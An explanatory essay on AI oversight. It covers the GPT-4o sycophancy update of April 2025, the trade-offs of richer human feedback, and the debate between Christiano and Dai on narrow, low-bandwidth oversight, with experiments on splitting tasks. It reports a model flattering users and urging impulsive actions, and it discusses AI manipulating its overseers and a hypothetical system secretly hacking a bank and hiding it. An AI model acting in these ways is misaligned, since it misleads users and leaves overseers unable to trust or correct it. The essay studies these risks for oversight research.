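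### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. One ChatGPT update used these marks as an additional reward signal, and also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

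The weight given to user approval can determine whether a system learns to prefer honest or flattering answers. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though users rate both answers the same as before. Collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would measure approval more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide how much it should count.

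The thumbs data were useful for some purposes because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the answer was right or that it was pleasant to read. Users also give it before they find out how the advice turns out, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

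OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar blind spot. The company had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their usage. These users seemed to like the model, and the other tests generally looked good, but none of those tests specifically measured sycophancy. A test that relies on the same kind of signal as the training will tend to miss the same faults.

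Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They could describe this in their own words, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating does not allow, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that it would block releases on the basis of such impressions even when the metrics looked good.

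The case shows that adding a feedback channel can make a system worse at learning what its overseers want, if the new channel reduces the weight given to one that was working. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI released several changes at once and has not published a test that separates their effects.

### Richer feedback and what it costs

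Collecting several types of feedback has had mixed results as a remedy. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six types and averaged the results. For one simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single type. For a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the average type, or slightly worse. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together, which suggests that including a poor type of feedback can make the combination worse.

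A program generated all of this feedback, so the experiment did not measure how much effort it would take people to provide it. A human rater would have to learn to score, compare, demonstrate, correct and describe. Descriptions of groups of similar situations held up best when Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, but they are hard to collect from people.

Asking people two different questions would require less new skill. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under partial return and regret, because each provides information that the other lacks. In their example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. People would have to give roughly twice as many answers, and the researchers' results suggest that people may find it hard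 to keep the two standards separate. The researchers have not yet tested the proposal.

Asking for an amount with each comparison, as Whitfill and Slocum did, adds much less work, although the gains were modest.

Rating the parts of an answer separately shows where the fault is. If a rater marks each sentence of a ten-sentence answer as good or bad, the marks can carry up to 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A false sentence in a friendly answer then earns less reward than the true ones around it. But the rater has to make ten judgements, and some faults, such as a missing warning, are not in any sentence.

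Written reasons address a different gap. According to *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), comparisons show which answer is better but not why, so a reward model can come to favour a trait that the raters never preferred. In the earlier robot example, one sentence from the owner about coffee and the laptop was enough for the robot to protect other electronics as well.

Asking people for reasons slows down feedback, however. The person who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip gave an answer about every four seconds. Adding a ten-word reason to each answer would take about twelve more seconds at average typing speed, so the person would give roughly a quarter as many answers in the same hour, not counting time to think. Lambert notes that researchers have explored written feedback and marking at this level of detail less than comparisons, and that both complicate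 data collection.

A written reason can also be misleading. A rater who had no real preference between two answers can still write a sensible reason for choosing one, and the agent may generalise from it more confidently than from a click. Developers can check for this by repeating a few questions later in the session. Repeating ten of 100 questions adds a tenth to the work and shows which of those ten answers the rater gives again. This won't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer did not intend. For that, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or comparing how different groups apply them.

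## The argument for deliberately narrow oversight

Overseers usually lose something when an interface is narrow, but some AI safety researchers argue that a narrow interface can also protect them. An AI system can mislead or manipulate the person judging it through a long report, a persuasive video or an extended conversation, but doing so in five words is much harder.

### How iterated amplification works

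The argument comes from work on iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes building up the training signal by combining solutions to easier problems. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The designers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the new model and harder questions. In an example from OpenAI, someone defending a computer network splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

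Suppose the person spends ten minutes on each question and has ten assistants, each as good as a person with ten minutes. Together they put in 110 minutes. If the new model imitates the group perfectly, each of the next ten assistants is worth 110 minutes, and the next answer reflects 1,110 minutes of work. One more round brings it to about 185 hours, although nobody has spent more than ten minutes on any one question. This works only if people can divide 185 hours of thinking into ten-minute pieces.

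### Two kinds of overseer

In 2018, researchers discussing the method began to distinguish two versions of the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer receives the whole problem and has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of it as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes anything longer to assistants unread. Because the set is finite, designers could in principle record the overseer's response to every input and replace the person with a lookup table.

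Deliberately narrow oversight mainly limits the display channel, whereas a joystick or a comparison mainly limits the command channel. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only a fragment but can answer in words, though the answers have to be short because each one becomes an input for whoever combines them. Designers would usually widen a joystick's channel if they could, but here they keep the channel narrow on purpose.

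A low-bandwidth overseer judges only a fragment of the task and sees all of that fragment, whereas the evaluators who misjudged the simulated robot hand's grasp had only a flat picture to go on. Seeing the whole fragment helps only if the right answer about it doesn't depend on anything outside it.

### Why small inputs might be safer

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more overseers does not help, because if one person finds the argument convincing, ten copies of that person will too.

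Christiano measures a question's complexity with Shannon's formula, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that someone choosing questions at random would come up with it. He hopes that even the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs to answer. If so, the group could break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

The scheme is safe only because the overseer lacks context, so each piece must reveal little about the question it came from. The piece "When did this happen?", for example, could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculates that if a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

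Small inputs are also easier to check for attacks. Someone who tests one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people get through 2 million. Christiano guesses that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which makes it feasible to do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. Specifying one of that many questions takes about 27 bits, or roughly five words of ordinary English. Christiano would feel "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, which corresponds to about 100 bits, or twenty words. Even at 1,000 times the rate of random sampling, ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to check that many.

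These thresholds are guesses, and Christiano says the definition of complexity can't be right. Harmless pieces can also combine into something harmful. If one person answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?", the resulting agent pursues its first guess about the user even if that guess is wrong. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano suggests asking instead what to do given a *best guess* about the user's values, because the answer could then be to find out more.

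### A request that loses its meaning

Dai's post is the main reply to this argument. It starts from an example Dai had earlier put to Christiano. A fluent translator has learned from thousands of sentences but can't state most of the rules they use, and can apply them only by reading the whole sentence. If ten people each translate a fragment, that knowledge is lost. Dai argues that understanding a request and being corrigible (roughly, being helpful and keeping the user in control) likewise depend on a sense of the whole situation that people can't fully put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments will therefore be too literal and will often not notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

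Suppose the robot arm spilled coffee on the laptop yesterday. Today its owner says, "Lovely, put it right next to the laptop again." Anyone who hears this and remembers the spill knows that the cup should go somewhere else. A low-bandwidth system might divide the request like this:

| Question | Answer from someone who sees only this question |
|---|---|
| What does "lovely" express? | Approval |
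| Where should the cup go? | Right next to the laptop |
| What does "again" refer to? | Where the cup went yesterday |

Each answer is reasonable, and whoever combines them will put the cup next to the laptop. Ten more people answering the same three questions would give the same answers. A fourth question, about what happened yesterday, would reveal the spill, but only someone who already suspects sarcasm would have a reason to ask it.

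Designers could add a rule that whenever someone praises an event, the system checks whether it went badly. That would probably help the system handle this request correctly. But somebody has to notice a pattern before they can write a rule for it, and Dai argues that people rely on many patterns they have never noticed.

### What Christiano concedes

Christiano accepts that some abilities can't be divided but proposes dividing tasks anyway. This produces what Christiano calls an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common questions. Translation, for example, will get worse, and the system may eventually know no French and recommend a dictionary instead. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the group can still learn what it needs from outside sources, including human experts.

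Dai replies that learning from experts raises the same problem. If the system shows experts large pieces, it risks manipulating them and then learning from their corrupted answers, but if it shows them small pieces, they can't use their tacit knowledge either. Christiano had already acknowledged that outside sources don't eliminate the risk, but he hoped they would at least separate it from the agent's training.

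Christiano's other reply distinguishes mistakes from disobedience. Dai gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence, which a competent system would probably avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it. Narrow oversight has to reliably prevent failures of corrigibility, but it can allow some failures of competence as long as the system stays correctable and becomes competent enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

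This makes the claim easier to defend, but it works best for mistakes the user can see and undo. The cup's owner can move the cup away from the laptop if they notice it in time, but a user who never discovers a bank hack can't correct it. Christiano called Dai's post a "reasonable but not decisive" objection, and Dai acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility. They did not settle whether a group of narrow overseers could learn enough about people to be useful.

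### Experiments on dividing tasks

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay from September to November 2018. Each programmer had ten minutes with the notes and code before handing them to someone new. The organisers expected one programmer working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes each, but solved only four. The longest attempt involved 41 programmers and failed partly because of an error in one line of code, which was hard to find in ten minutes.

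One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players were inexperienced, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare them with people working alone. The players could also look at everything, so the experiment limited their time more than what they could see.

The research organisation Ought (2020) limited what each judge could see. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a short argument for the claim from quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument but not the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

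Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly, compared with 55 percent when judges saw only the claim. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent.

Some of the errors seem to illustrate Dai's objection. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review, which mentions that one is a college graduate, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the second expert couldn't easily fit that evidence into a short quotation.

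*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested human help on 122 questions that were difficult for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, and people helped with the roughly one-fifth where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because each dataset had only about 15 questions. Across all 122, individual answers were right about 26 percent of the time with subtasks and 28 percent without.

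Splitting questions did not improve results on any of the three deception-detection datasets. The model divided up the surface content of a conversation, so a chat about gardening became a series of questions about gardening. None of those questions was about whether the AI system in the chat was behaving suspiciously, so more answers to them would not have helped.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), tried to fix this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall goal. Three of the study's 416 raters answered each of 3,957 items. Their combined answers were right 62.5 percent of the time without help and 64.5 percent when Google's Gemini model split the task for them. With that help, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on items Gemini got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent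 on items it got wrong.

An overseer is most useful when the model is wrong, so the small overall gain is misleading. Shi and colleagues also found that on one dataset the model had filled in answers to 96 percent of the subtasks, which left people mostly reviewing its work. They caution that the comparison does not show that the assistance caused these differences.

The evidence on the main safety claim is thin. In both 2026 studies, people saw all the subtasks and the model's suggested answers, which gave the model more opportunity to influence them. Ought's judges had a much narrower view, and some judged arguments for false claims. But Ought compared longer arguments with shorter ones, so its results don't show whether judges who saw a single step were harder to mislead than judges who saw everything.

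### Putting the pieces back together

Someone also has to combine the answers, and this can fail even if every answer is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will mislead about once in ten million cases. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, all ten will mislead in one case in five. A reviewer who sees only one paper can't tell whether it shares an assumption with the others.

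Bowkis and colleagues add that some pieces will still need difficult judgements, such as how much a particular experiment shows. They think dividing a task is useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training an AI system to divide complex tasks, because people find this hard. That would save human effort, but the person would rely on the AI system to include the question that matters. A related project, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, asks whether an agent that behaves well on every piece will also behave well on the whole task.

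Another approach leaves the task whole and divides the supervision by expertise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists who can't identify the right answer can rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist might rule out one of ten equally likely diagnoses, which provides 0.15 bits of information. This is nearly the reverse of low-bandwidth oversight, because the specialist can see the whole case but gives a very limited answer.

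### What would settle the disagreement

The choice between broad and narrow oversight depends partly on how common and how harmful manipulation is. Suppose an overseer who sees whole requests misreads 2 percent of the ordinary ones and falls for half of the manipulative ones, while a narrow system of small judgements misreads 10 percent of the ordinary ones but never falls for manipulation. If one successful manipulation does as much harm as 1,000 misreadings, the narrow system is safer once more than about one request in 6,000 is manipulative. If it does only ten times as much harm as a misreading, the threshold is about one in 60.

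An experiment could test Christiano's argument and Dai's objection by giving the same requests to two groups, one that sees each request whole and one that sees it in pieces. Some requests would contain manipulative material, and others would be ordinary requests that depend on tone or context. If the second group understood nearly as many ordinary requests as the first, Dai's objection would be much weaker. Christiano's argument would be much weaker if the second group fell for manipulation as often as the first, which might happen if the writer spread the manipulative material across many harmless-looking pieces.

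In the discussion with Dai, Christiano hoped for experiments that would clearly show how people can divide complex tasks and where dividing them introduces harmful behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests that could help. In one, an AI system hides errors in a collection of research papers, and people try to find the errors with the help of other AI systems. In another, non-experts judge questions whose answers experts can check. Researchers could run either test with both whole documents and fragments, and would know the right answers in advance.
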